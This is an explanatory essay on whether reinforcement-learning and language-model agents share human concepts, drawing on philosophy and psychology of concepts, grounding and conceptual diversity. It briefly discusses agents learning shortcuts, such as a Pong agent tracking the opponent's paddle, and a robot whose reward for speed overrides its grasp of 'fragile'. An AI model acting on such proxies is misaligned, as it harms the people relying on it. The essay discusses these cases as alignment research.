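# Do autonomous agents understand concepts as people use them?

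## What are concepts, and what kinds of agent are in question?

In the video game Pong, two players slide paddles up and down to bat a ball past each other. A computer program can learn the game by trial and error if it earns a reward for returning the ball. One program that learned this way based its moves on its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Such an agent can do what people want for a while and still use different concepts from theirs. Anyone watching a program play Pong would assume it was following the ball, because a human player has to, but it may not be. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can sensibly try to make them share values. They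 call this agreement concept alignment, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Two people can talk about apples even if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one.

### What concepts do for people

A concept is whatever lets an agent sort things into a kind, draw inferences about them and act accordingly. Its extension is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of *bird* includes robins, penguins and dodos. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), most cognitive scientists treat them as mental representations. Some philosophers treat them as abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats, and others as abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. Defining a concept by what it lets an agent do is closest to the abilities view.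 This definition suits a comparison between people and machines because it doesn't require first settling what concepts are made of in either.

Sorting comes first because no two things are exactly alike. *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) gives the example of food. Edible things have no look or smell in common, so an animal with a varied diet has to treat very different things as the same for the purpose of eating. Inference builds on sorting, so someone who takes an unfamiliar creature for a bird will expect it to lay eggs without having seen it do so. People also use concepts to communicate, and concepts are less flexible in this use. A person can privately leave open whether something is a bird or merely birdlike, but calling it a bird commits them to one answer.

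People use concepts to plan. A gardener who wants to keep birds off the cherries can put up a net without listing the species it has to stop. People also make up concepts to suit a plan, such as "things to take from one's home in a fire", which Lupyan describes as organised around value and irreplaceability.

In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed two principles behind the categories that cultures settle on. The first is that people want as much information as possible for as little mental effort as possible. The second is that, in the world as people perceive it, some features tend to occur together, as wings do with feathers more often than with fur. Rosch pointed out that a dog's world must have a structure of smells that people cannot detect, and that a perceiver's needs help determine which features it notices. If that is right, an agent with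 other inputs and needs could follow the same two principles and end up with different categories.

### Definitions, prototypes, exemplars and theories

In the oldest account of concepts, usually called the classical theory, a concept is a definition, or a list of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. For *bird* the list might be "animal with feathers, wings and a beak". Smith and Medin (1981) stress that on this view one summary covers the whole class, with no separate entries for the robin, the chicken or a pet canary called Fluffy. The theory is attractive because the same list explains how people learn a concept (they assemble the conditions), how they apply it (they check whether something meets the conditions) and what it refers to (whatever meets them).

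The view that concepts are definitions has two main problems. First, philosophers have found very few definitions that survive counterexamples. They have been arguing over *knowledge* since 1963, when Edmund Gettier attacked the standard definition, and still have no agreed replacement. Second, a definition makes all members of a category equal, but people don't treat them that way. To most people a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin does. This also affects how they reason. Lupyan reports that people who hear that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans do will readily extend this to all birds, but are less willing to when they hear the same about penguins. The effect persists even when a concept has a good definition, as many people deny that a triangle with three unequal sides is a "real" triangle.

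Prototype theory starts from these differences. In this theory, something counts as a bird if it has enough of the features that birds tend to have, and the best examples have the most. Rosch made part of this precise with cue validity. The validity of a feature $x$ for a category $y$ is the conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$, the chance that a thing belongs to the category given that it has the feature. Feathers have a high validity for *bird* because nearly everything with feathers is a bird, while eyes have a low one because most things with eyes are not birds. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the members people rate as most typical share the most features with the rest of their category and the fewest with neighbouring categories. People are also quicker to confirm that typical members belong to the category, and children learn those members earlier.

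Rosch called talk of "the prototype" of a natural category a "convenient grammatical fiction", shorthand for people's judgements of how good an example something is. She cautioned that these judgements do not reveal how the mind stores the category, because several kinds of storage could produce them.

One possibility is that people store no summary at all, only remembered examples. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, worked this out in detail. A new item calls up stored items that resemble it, and the evidence that it belongs to a category is its summed similarity to the stored members of that category, divided by its summed similarity to everything stored:

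$$\text{evidence for } j = \frac{\sum_{e \in j} \text{sim}(i,e)}{\sum_{\text{all } e} \text{sim}(i,e)}$$

Medin and Schaffer scored how similar two items are on each feature, from 0 to 1, and multiplied the scores instead of adding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone remembers one sparrow and one mouse and now sees a bat. The bat matches the sparrow in size and flight (1 for each) but has fur where the sparrow has feathers (0.05), so the product is 0.05. It matches the mouse in size and fur but differs in flying (0.3), so the product is 0.3. The evidence for *bird* is the sparrow's share of the two products combined, 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14 per cent. Because the scores are multiplied, one large difference keeps the product low however many other features match. Medin and Schaffer use this to explain why nobody takes a mannequin for a human being.

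Prototypes and exemplars are hard to tell apart by experiment. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots that were distortions of a few originals. The learners never saw the originals during training, but afterwards they classified the originals better than new distortions and almost as well as the patterns they had studied. This suggests that they had extracted an average, but Medin and Schaffer replied that stored examples alone could give the same result, because an original resembles many of the studied patterns. In their own four experiments with shapes and schematic faces, their model fitted the data better than rivals that added up the evidence from separate features. The textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation* fairly objects that subjects in this kind of experiment see a handful of items repeatedly, whereas hardly anyone studies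 individual squirrels or chairs, and much of what people know about a category comes from general statements that they hear or read.

Similarity of either sort also doesn't easily explain more considered judgements. If a surgeon alters a dog until it looks like a raccoon, most people, including children, say that it is still a dog. The usual explanation is that a concept is tied to a small theory of its subject, in this case a rough biology in which hidden properties count for more than looks. This also helps explain why the concept *bird* groups together wings, beaks and feathers but not eyes, feet and skin, which every bird also has. Wings, for example, explain how birds fly, while skin explains nothing particular to birds. The problem is that people's theories differ. If the content of *bird* depends on everything a person believes about birds, an ornithologist and a toddler don't share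 the concept, and perhaps no two people do.

The question remains unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pluralist answer that seems reasonable, in which people use prototypes for quick sorting and theories for reflection, and a single concept may involve both. If so, an agent could agree with people about robins but disagree with them about the altered dog.

### How children acquire concepts

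The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) that children start with more than raw sensation, because evolution supplies them with concepts for objects, for agents with goals, and for number. Babies who watch crackers go into two buckets keep a tally and use it to choose which bucket to crawl to. Carey's evidence for innateness is mostly indirect. The youngest babies tested were about two months old in the experiments on objects and about five months old in those on agents, and she concedes that this leaves a lot of time for learning.

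Words can help children group things by kind rather than by looks. In one study that Lupyan describes, two-and-a-half-year-olds saw a picture of a typical bird and heard that it lives in a nest. They often judged by looks, deciding that a similar-looking stegosaurus lives in a nest too and that a dodo does not. When the experimenters labelled the pictures, calling the bird a bird, the children were more likely to judge by kind.

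Carey's larger claim is that words can come before the concepts they will express. The child first learns a set of words as placeholders, which have little meaning beyond their relations to one another, and gives them fuller meaning later. She calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Her best case is counting. Shortly after their second birthday, American middle-class children can recite the number words and imitate counting when someone asks "how many?". At that stage "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means first, and take every other number word to mean something like "some". They learn "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". This goes on for a year and a half or two years, and only then do they see that each step along the list means one more thing in the set. From then on they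 understand all the numbers they can recite.

Before that point, the gap shows up in every test. A child who knows only "one" and "two" cannot produce a set of five on request or say what happens to a set of five when somebody adds one more. Children who pass any of these tests pass all of them. So a child can use number words in the right order and on the right occasions for well over a year without the concepts behind them. This is a good reason not to take fluent speech as proof of understanding.

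A child may also attach a different concept to an adult's word. Young children say with confidence that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. Carey thinks this is because they have a single notion of heaviness where adults have two, weight and density. Some of her claims about wholesale change in childhood remain controversial, though this example has held up better than most. As Rane and colleagues note, other researchers think that placeholder words gain meaning in different ways from the analogies Carey emphasises, and the symbol grounding problem, the question of how words connect to things, underlies all the proposals.

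### Agents that learn from reward and agents built on language

The Pong program is a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the positions and speeds of the ball and the two paddles. Often the agent observes only part of the state, such as the picture on the screen. An action is a move the agent can make, here up, down or stay. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, perhaps 1 for returning the ball and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, usually a neural network that gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in state $s$.

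Training looks for a policy that makes the expected total of future reward as large as possible,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The network starts out with more or less random moves. After each batch of play the training algorithm adjusts it so that actions with better results than expected become more likely.

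The designer has an intended concept, the human concept that the agent is supposed to follow, which here is the ball. The network receives only the screen and the reward, and neither labels the ball. If the opponent's paddle reliably indicates where the ball is going, a policy that tracks the paddle gets as much reward as one that tracks the ball, so the reward does not favor either policy.

A language-based agent chooses its actions with a language model. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text to predict each word or fragment of a word from what comes before. They then train it further on example answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that runs. Training on ratings and tasks is usually reinforcement learning again, with the language model as the policy.

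To turn the model into an agent, developers put it in a loop with tools. Say a shopkeeper asks it to move all complaints into a separate folder. The agent calls a tool to open the first email, reasons in writing about whether it is a complaint, calls another tool to move it or leave it, reads the result and goes on to the next. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes each turn as two steps. The model first generates reasoning from the agent's memory and latest observation, then generates an action from that reasoning and the memory. The paper adds that this grounds the action in the plan, though whether a particular action really follows from the reasoning before it has to be tested. Here the intended concept is *complaint*, and a mistake about its extension, the set of emails that count as complaints, could leave a customer without a reply.

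Robots can work in a similar way. A vision-language model learns from images and text together. When it controls a robot, it receives camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". Some of these systems choose from a set of ready-made movements. Others are trained further on recordings of robots at work and produce the motor commands themselves. Speed is a practical difficulty. Arunkumar and colleagues report that Magma, a system for robots that takes in video and signals about the robot's own body, processes the video too slowly to control quick reactions.

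Arunkumar and colleagues present language-based agents as a break with reinforcement learning, because they rely on general knowledge from text instead of a narrow reward for each task. They are right about where the knowledge starts. An agent that learns Pong from scratch gets whatever concepts it has from reward. A language model learns from the writing of people who already distinguished birds from bats and complaints from questions, so it can pick up many of those distinctions before anyone rewards it. But reward then shapes the language model too, and it may change how the agent uses a concept without changing the concept. When the shopkeeper's agent leaves an angry email in the inbox, it may be unable to recognise a complaint, or it may recognise one and act on something else.

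## What would it take for an agent to share a human concept?

Suppose a family wants its household robot, which clears the table and loads the dishwasher, to take care with fragile things. By "fragile" they mean roughly *likely to break under a knock that most things survive*, though few people would put it that way. For three months the robot moves wine glasses slowly and saucepans fast, and when asked which things on the table are fragile, it gives the same answers the family would. But the first time it unpacks the shopping, it drops a bag of tins on the eggs.

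Before the eggs, everything fragile that the robot had handled was glass or china, so it would have made no mistakes if it had learned *glass or china* instead of *fragile*. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which matches the intended concept in training but not elsewhere.

### Why agreement on familiar cases is not enough

Another three months with the same crockery would not have revealed the problem. The problem also extends beyond this case, because any finite record of how someone has used a word fits many different concepts.

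The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word, "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. Then all thousand were also grue. If a generalisation gains support simply from its instances, "all emeralds are grue" has as much support as "all emeralds are green", but it implies that the next emerald out of the ground will be blue. Almost everybody expects a green one. The emeralds seen so far fit both predictions, so that expectation comes from how people generalise.

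A robot could in principle have a grue-like concept of fragility, such as *breakable if it was in the house before Tuesday, and heavy otherwise*. *Glass or china* is a much likelier rival because it is an ordinary category that people use when they sort the recycling. In both cases the examples don't settle how to classify new objects, so the learner has to work that out. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how people manage this with a word like "avocado". One person passes on a small "seed" instead of the huge set of all avocados, and the seed grows into the intended concept because both people live in the same world. This works only if the learner extends the seed as the teacher would, and we can't assume that a machine will.

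In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked a similar question about meaning. He imagined someone who has so far added only numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer is 125, but a sceptic suggests that it should be 5, because this person has always used the plus sign to mean "quus". Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the definition, which in symbols is

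$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. The same argument applies to ordinary words, and PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* gives the example of "table".

As Miller explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, the sceptic concludes that no fact makes addition the function the person had in mind, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can tell which function it was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems with the reply that the missing fact is the person's disposition to say "125" if asked. Dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. People also make systematic mistakes, and on this view someone who always forgets to carry would be computing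 some other function perfectly. Finally, a disposition settles only what a person will answer, not what they *ought* to answer given what they mean by "plus".

The last problem applies to the robot too. Even a complete account of how it would treat every object in the world wouldn't show which treatments were errors. Identifying errors requires an outside standard, and the obvious one here is how the family uses "fragile". An engineer can therefore ask whether the robot's use matches the family's without settling what the robot really means. It is harder to say whether the family's own use is definite enough to serve as a standard.

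Plus and quus differ in at least one case, as do green and grue. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, described rivals that match in every case. In his example, a linguist finds that speakers of an unknown language assent to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present, and translates it as "rabbit". But the word might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, to attached parts of a rabbit, or to the single scattered object that all rabbits make up. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and pointing at one means pointing at them all. The linguist could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", but would first have to know which local expression means "the same". Quine thought that a translator could keep any of the readings by adjusting the translation of that expression.

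Quine's rival interpretations matter least for the robot. If it applied "fragile" to momentary stages of wine glasses, it would still pick up every wine glass gently. Under a rival interpretation of Goodman's sort, it could treat an egg as not fragile and break it.

### New cases, inferences and action

Agreement on new cases is therefore a better standard than agreement on old ones, but only if the new cases distinguish *fragile* from alternatives such as *glass or china* or *looks like glass*. More wine glasses wouldn't help, because all three concepts apply to them. An egg or a dried-flower wreath would help because it is fragile but not made of glass or china, and so would a polycarbonate tumbler, which looks like glass but isn't fragile. Finding such cases systematically is a separate measurement problem.

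A robot might pass even this test and still not share the family's concept of "fragile". Suppose it sorts every object correctly but doesn't expect a fragile thing to break if it falls, or see any reason to put it at the top of the box. It would apply the label to the same objects as the family but infer nothing from it. People use concepts to draw inferences, so the robot's inferences have to match theirs as well.

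People can use the same word for a long time without noticing that they infer different things from it. Rane and colleagues give the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who share the word "motion". The Aristotelian uses it to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian to explain how projectiles fly, and neither can assess the other's claims in their own terms. Rane and colleagues also describe a young child and an adult who watch someone pour the same amount of juice into two glasses, where the child thinks the taller glass holds more. Both can say "more juice" and often apply it to the same glass, but they will have trouble agreeing on a fair share.

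A person can also be able to infer with a concept but not sort things by it, or the reverse. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) draws on the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, which is roughly a grasp of how a word connects with other words, and referential competence, the ability to apply it to things. Some kinds of brain damage impair one and leave the other intact. So a robot that can explain why glass shatters may be unable to find the fragile thing on a crowded shelf, and good performance on either task is weak evidence of ability at the other.

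To share a concept, an agent has to make the inferences people count on when they use the word for the job at hand. When the word is "fragile" and the job is packing, these include inferences about what needs wrapping and what can bear weight. Requiring every inference to match would be too strict, since an engineer knows things about crack propagation that the family doesn't, and they still share the concept *fragile*. People also rely on one another's expertise. An owner may leave it to a restorer to say whether the varnish on a painting is fragile.

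The concept should also affect what the agent does, though the agent doesn't have to do what people want. A vandal looking for something to smash needs the concept *fragile* as much as a furniture mover does, and may be just as good at applying it. Both treat fragile things differently from sturdy ones, in ways that depend on their aims.

If the robot calls a vase fragile and then throws it into a box, the word may have no connection with what controls its arms, in which case the robot has at most half of the concept. Or the connection may exist, but something else, perhaps a reward for speed, outweighs it. One way to find out is to remove the time pressure. If the robot then handles the vase more gently than a saucepan, it already had the concept. If it still treats them alike whatever its goal, its use of the word "fragile" is not connected to how it handles objects.

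### Correction and context

Suppose a robot breaks some eggs, and someone tells it that eggs are fragile too. If it shares the concept, or is close to sharing it, it will also take more care with light bulbs and meringues, which nobody mentioned, but not with potatoes, which are also food. If it only adds eggs to a list, it will need another correction for each new kind of thing. How the robot generalizes the correction is evidence of whether it shares the concept, and often better evidence than the original mistake, since people make mistakes too.

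Even a robot that made no mistakes would need to accept correction, because the right use of a word changes with the situation. People don't call a jam jar fragile when they put it in a cupboard, but they do when it is about to spend six hours in the back of a van. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of a client who asks for a poster to be made "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The designer thinks of bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons, while the client meant less text and bolder shapes that a child could take in from across the room, and the request fits both readings. If the client had asked for a "clearer" poster, the lettering would still have mattered, but the dull colours could have stayed.

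Subramonyam and colleagues trace these differences to the situation, each person's goals and what each already knows. People mostly resolve them easily. Rane and colleagues note that someone thinking of a red apple readily switches on hearing that the apple is green. How to build this kind of conversational repair into an agent is a question about teaching, but if an agent can't take part in it, its concepts will keep diverging from those of the people around it, however good they were at the start.

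Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that, in most cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language makes sense of this. If he was right, no fixed thing explains all the uses of "fragile" in advance, and understanding the word means being able to take part in the practice of using it. Kripke drew on Wittgenstein for a response that accepts the sceptic's argument. He asked when other people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus", rather than looking for a fact about the speaker. Roughly, they are entitled to say so as long as the person's sums agree with theirs often enough. This restores the difference between what someone ought to answer and what they are disposed to answer, because the community can call even a strongly disposed answer wrong. But this account assumes that members of the community agree with one another.

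### Whose use counts

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested how far people agree. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and the other half about politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or more like a penguin. Every question came up twice, to show how consistent each person was. Participants also guessed, for each answer, how many people out of 100 would give the same one.

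People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, while agreement between different people averaged 50 per cent. To estimate the number of versions of each concept, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts people into groups with similar answers. Its starting assumptions favour few groups: before any answers are taken into account, the hundredth person has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting a new one. The model also allows for inconsistency in people's own answers, so carelessness shouldn't produce extra groups. Even so, they estimated between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

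The participants had little idea how many people would answer as they did. Unless agreement was very high, they guessed about two thirds, whatever the true figure. Most believed they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes or no to 105 questions about each of two animals or two politicians, such as whether a finch is smart. The number of groups was much the same, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

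These numbers measure differences in the associations around a concept, and they probably overstate differences in its extension, the set of things it applies to. People rarely use the concept *finch* to decide whether finches are more like whales or penguins, and two people who disagree about that can still point to the same birds in the garden. The disagreement over seals may be about what "graceful" means, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. However, they asked a fairly uniform group of people about a small number of items, and they argue that a larger study would find more variety. The finding about overconfidence seems to matter more here, because people who overestimate how many others share their understanding of a word are likely to make the same mistake about a robot that talks as they do.

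Some disagreement arises because a thing is borderline for everybody, not because people have different concepts. The linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places and disagree most about untypical ones. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces, one feature at a time, to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, with each face passing from one person to the next. Another 684 people then rated the emotions in 1,028 of the faces, and disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces expressed something positive or negative. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. So people can differ over clear cases too, although in this experiment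 they differed mostly over how strongly the word applied, not whether it did.

Averaging over people does not obviously solve the problem. Marti and colleagues repeat a warning from two earlier psychologists that the "average person" in such data may resemble nobody who took part. In practice, people often choose a meaning to suit their purpose. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes. It chose vegetable because it took the law to follow the ordinary meaning of the word rather than the botanical one. A botanist who calls a tomato a fruit is using the word in a different sense and isn't wrong about tomatoes.

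A manufacturer could also write its own definition of "fragile" and build it into every robot. Philosophers call deliberately designing better concepts conceptual engineering. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, asks who has the authority to decide that one concept is better than another, and how its designers will persuade anyone to use it. Both questions apply to the manufacturer. If the definition leaves out the family's dried flowers, the family will still call them fragile, and the robot will apply its definition consistently without being useful to them.

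People also differ in which concepts they have. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) describes the Korean concept of *jeong*, a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and grows slowly. Kim says that an outsider would have to learn a good deal about Korean culture to really understand it. An English reader could use this definition to sort a few easy cases, but would be unwise to rely on it to judge which of a Korean family's friendships have jeong. Kim thinks the gap between people and machines is wider still, since machines don't have families or a wish to survive. Because people's concepts differ, there is no single set of "human concepts" for an agent to acquire, and anyone who claims that an agent shares a concept has to specify which people it shares the concept with.

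### Shared structure or shared use

Rane and colleagues set the demanding aim of making communication with AI systems in ordinary language functionally equivalent to communication among people. By this they mean that the words have enough shared meaning for someone to work with a machine as they would with a colleague, without strange mistakes no colleague would make. This requires at least as much shared meaning as people have with one another, and they say researchers will have to study people to find out how much that is. If Marti and colleagues are even roughly right, it is less than most people imagine.

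Rane and colleagues also hold that good performance with language isn't enough to show that the aim has been met. They take the gavagai example to show that what people say leaves open what they mean, and conclude that mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure. Their view fits the idea that concepts are mental representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that supporters of this idea argue that structured representations explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. The same argument applies to the robot, because its memory is finite. If it handles one unfamiliar object after another correctly, something in it must be functioning as a general concept.

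Quine drew almost the opposite lesson from his own example. He thought there was nothing to linguistic meaning beyond "dispositions to respond overtly to socially observable stimulations", so he would not have looked for a hidden structure to settle what "gavagai" means. He compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes clipped into identical elephants, with the twigs inside each bush running differently. One of his cases is a man who can't tell red from green by colour alone, but whom other people have taught to call the right things "red". Using brightness, shape and setting together, he applies the word to sunsets and boiled lobsters but not to grass or live lobsters. He and his neighbours can talk about red things without much trouble, although their internal processes are quite different.

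Someone who thinks that meaning is use can therefore reply to Rane and colleagues that shared inner structure can't be a requirement for machines, because people communicate without it. Looking inside the machine wouldn't solve Quine's puzzle either, because a pattern in a neural network that is active whenever a rabbit is in view is also active whenever a rabbit stage or an attached rabbit part is in view.

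The reply is right about what sharing a concept consists in, but it gives too little weight to how anyone could find out whether an agent shares one. Quine says only that the colour-blind man is "pretty good" with "red", but knowing how the man identifies red things tells us where he will go wrong. If he sees a red card and a green card of equal brightness side by side on a plain table, with no shape or setting to help him, he will have to guess. Anyone who knew his method could predict this, which nobody could do from his record with lobsters and sunsets. Inner structure matters in the same way for the robot. Its owners can never test it on everything, but if they learned that it relied on shininess, they would know to worry about the eggs.

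This also fits Rane and colleagues' call for stricter evidence from machines than from people, because people can assume that others have similar bodies and experiences but can't assume this of a machine. Their point is about evidence and would hold even if sharing a concept were only a matter of how it is used.

### A standard that depends on the purpose

Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that people who work together share concepts well enough when their remaining differences don't matter for the task. They call this "task-sufficient" alignment. The size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. Two people can work together well despite having very different associations with a word, while a slight disagreement about a safety requirement can ruin the job. They apply the idea to AI systems without assuming that these systems have anything like human concepts.

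Combining this with the earlier tests gives a workable standard. An agent shares a concept with certain people, for a certain purpose, to the extent that it applies the concept as they would, including to new cases, draws the inferences they rely on, can use the result in choosing what to do, and adjusts appropriately when they correct it. Disagreements that do more harm count for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two robots are packing a family's belongings. One wrongly treats 50 objects in 1,000 as fragile and wastes ten seconds on each. The other makes only two mistakes in 1,000, but crushes an heirloom each time. The first robot is closer to sharing the family's concept for the purpose of packing, even though it disagrees with them more often.

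By this standard, whether an agent shares a concept can depend on the task. A robot that knows glass, china and eggs are fragile may share the family's concept of fragility well enough to tidy the kitchen, but not nearly well enough to load the van, where jam jars and some of the furniture also count as fragile. Sometimes the family will disagree about an object, such as an old hardback with a loose spine. Then neither answer counts against the robot, and it should ask.

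## Can an agent share our concepts without senses or a body?

The robot that dropped tins on the eggs could at least see and touch them. Many language-based agents work only from text. If someone asks one how to tell when a pear is ripe, it will answer that the flesh near the stem gives a little under the thumb, even though it has no body and has never seen or touched a pear.

Whether such an agent shares the concept *ripe* is three questions. Does its word "ripe" refer to ripeness, or does the word only tend to appear near "pear"? Has it captured what people learn about ripe pears by smelling, squeezing and eating them? And could it pick the ripe ones out of a bowl? Philosophers have mostly argued about reference, and most of the experiments measure sensory knowledge. An agent could do well on both and still be unable to pick out the ripe pears.

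### The symbol grounding problem

Grounding is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the things it is about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine that only manipulates symbols could have this connection. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word they look up leads only to more characters they can't read. Harnad thought this was difficult but possible for an adult who already speaks another language, since people have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone with no first language. A program that manipulates symbols by rule is like the person with no first language. People can interpret its output as being about horses, but the meaning comes from the readers, as it does with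 the marks in a book.

Harnad took one of his examples from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room (1980), and their problems are easy to confuse. Searle imagined himself receiving messages in Chinese, following rules based only on the characters' shapes, and sending replies that would pass for a native speaker's. He would understand no Chinese, so he argued that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle was asking about understanding, which he left unexplained. Harnad asked only how symbols inside a machine could be about something, whether or not the machine understands them. Searle also meant his argument to count against neural networks, whereas Harnad hoped they would be part of the solution.

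Harnad's solution starts with the difference between discriminating and identifying. Discriminating between two horses means telling them apart, and something like a copy of the shapes they cast on the eye is enough for that. Identifying them means calling both "horse", which requires a detector for the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else one might confuse with them. A neural network could learn such a detector from examples and feedback. Once some words have detectors, others can be learned from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. So even on Harnad's view, people can learn many concepts without experiencing the things themselves, as long as the definitions eventually lead back to words that connect to the senses. A model that has learned from text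 alone has no such words.

### The octopus argument

Language models differ from the symbol systems Harnad had in mind. They turn each word or fragment of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts closer together. The vector for "pear" ends up near the one for "apple" because the words are used in similar ways, whereas the letters p-e-a-r are arbitrary. But the model still learns this similarity from text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's problem returns in a new form.

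Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

1. The form of language is the part that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page or sounds.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to convey, which is usually about the world.
3. A model that trains only on text receives form and nothing else.
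4. Nobody can learn how two things are related by studying only one of them.
5. Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns from patterns in the messages to predict how each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can pass by offering congratulations, because similar messages have drawn congratulations before. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful reply because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

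The bear example is less convincing now, because current language models give sensible advice about bears. They have learned from vastly more text than two islanders could exchange, and much of it concerns bears. Bender and Koller can still reply that the islander supplies the meaning of the advice, as with the congratulations. But then no amount of good advice would count against their argument, and it has to be judged on its premises.

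The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. People write that they left a hard pear on the windowsill for a few days because pears really do soften, so relations among words partly reflect relations among things. A street map with the names removed still shows how the streets connect, but not which town they are in. Similarly, a model may learn much of the world's structure from text, but the argument is still right that it may need something to tie that structure to the world. The third premise no longer describes most agents in use, since developers also train them on images, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results.

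### Meaning that comes from other speakers

Other speakers may connect an agent's words to the things they refer to. In the 1970s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what a person's words refer to depends partly on the rest of the community, a view now called social externalism. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell and he would defer to them. Burge imagined a patient who suspects that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong, but he still has the concept of arthritis. His mistaken belief is about arthritis, and he will accept the doctor's correction.

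If people can have concepts on these terms, perhaps a chatbot can too. Suppose a medical chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a tattoo, the user corrects it, and it stops using the word for such marks. It has adjusted its use of the word to match that of people who know better, which is most of what deference requires. It can also rely on other people's senses. It can find out whether patients have headaches by asking them, just as someone who has lost their sense of smell can ask a housemate whether the milk is off.

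Unlike Burge's patient, who has aches and a false belief about arthritis, the chatbot has only textbook knowledge of the disease. Some philosophers hold that nobody can have the concept *pain* without having felt pain, or the concept *red* without having seen red. If they are right, the chatbot lacks those two concepts, but it could still have the concept *arthritis*.

A more serious difficulty is that deference only helps a system whose words are already about something. One reply appeals to the system's purpose. A program built only to continue text needs to track which words tend to follow "headache", but the success of a program built to advise patients depends on whether they have headaches. That is a reason to say that the second program's internal states are about headaches and not just about the word. This reply is plausible, but the two kinds of program are hard to separate in practice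 because developers usually build the second out of the first.

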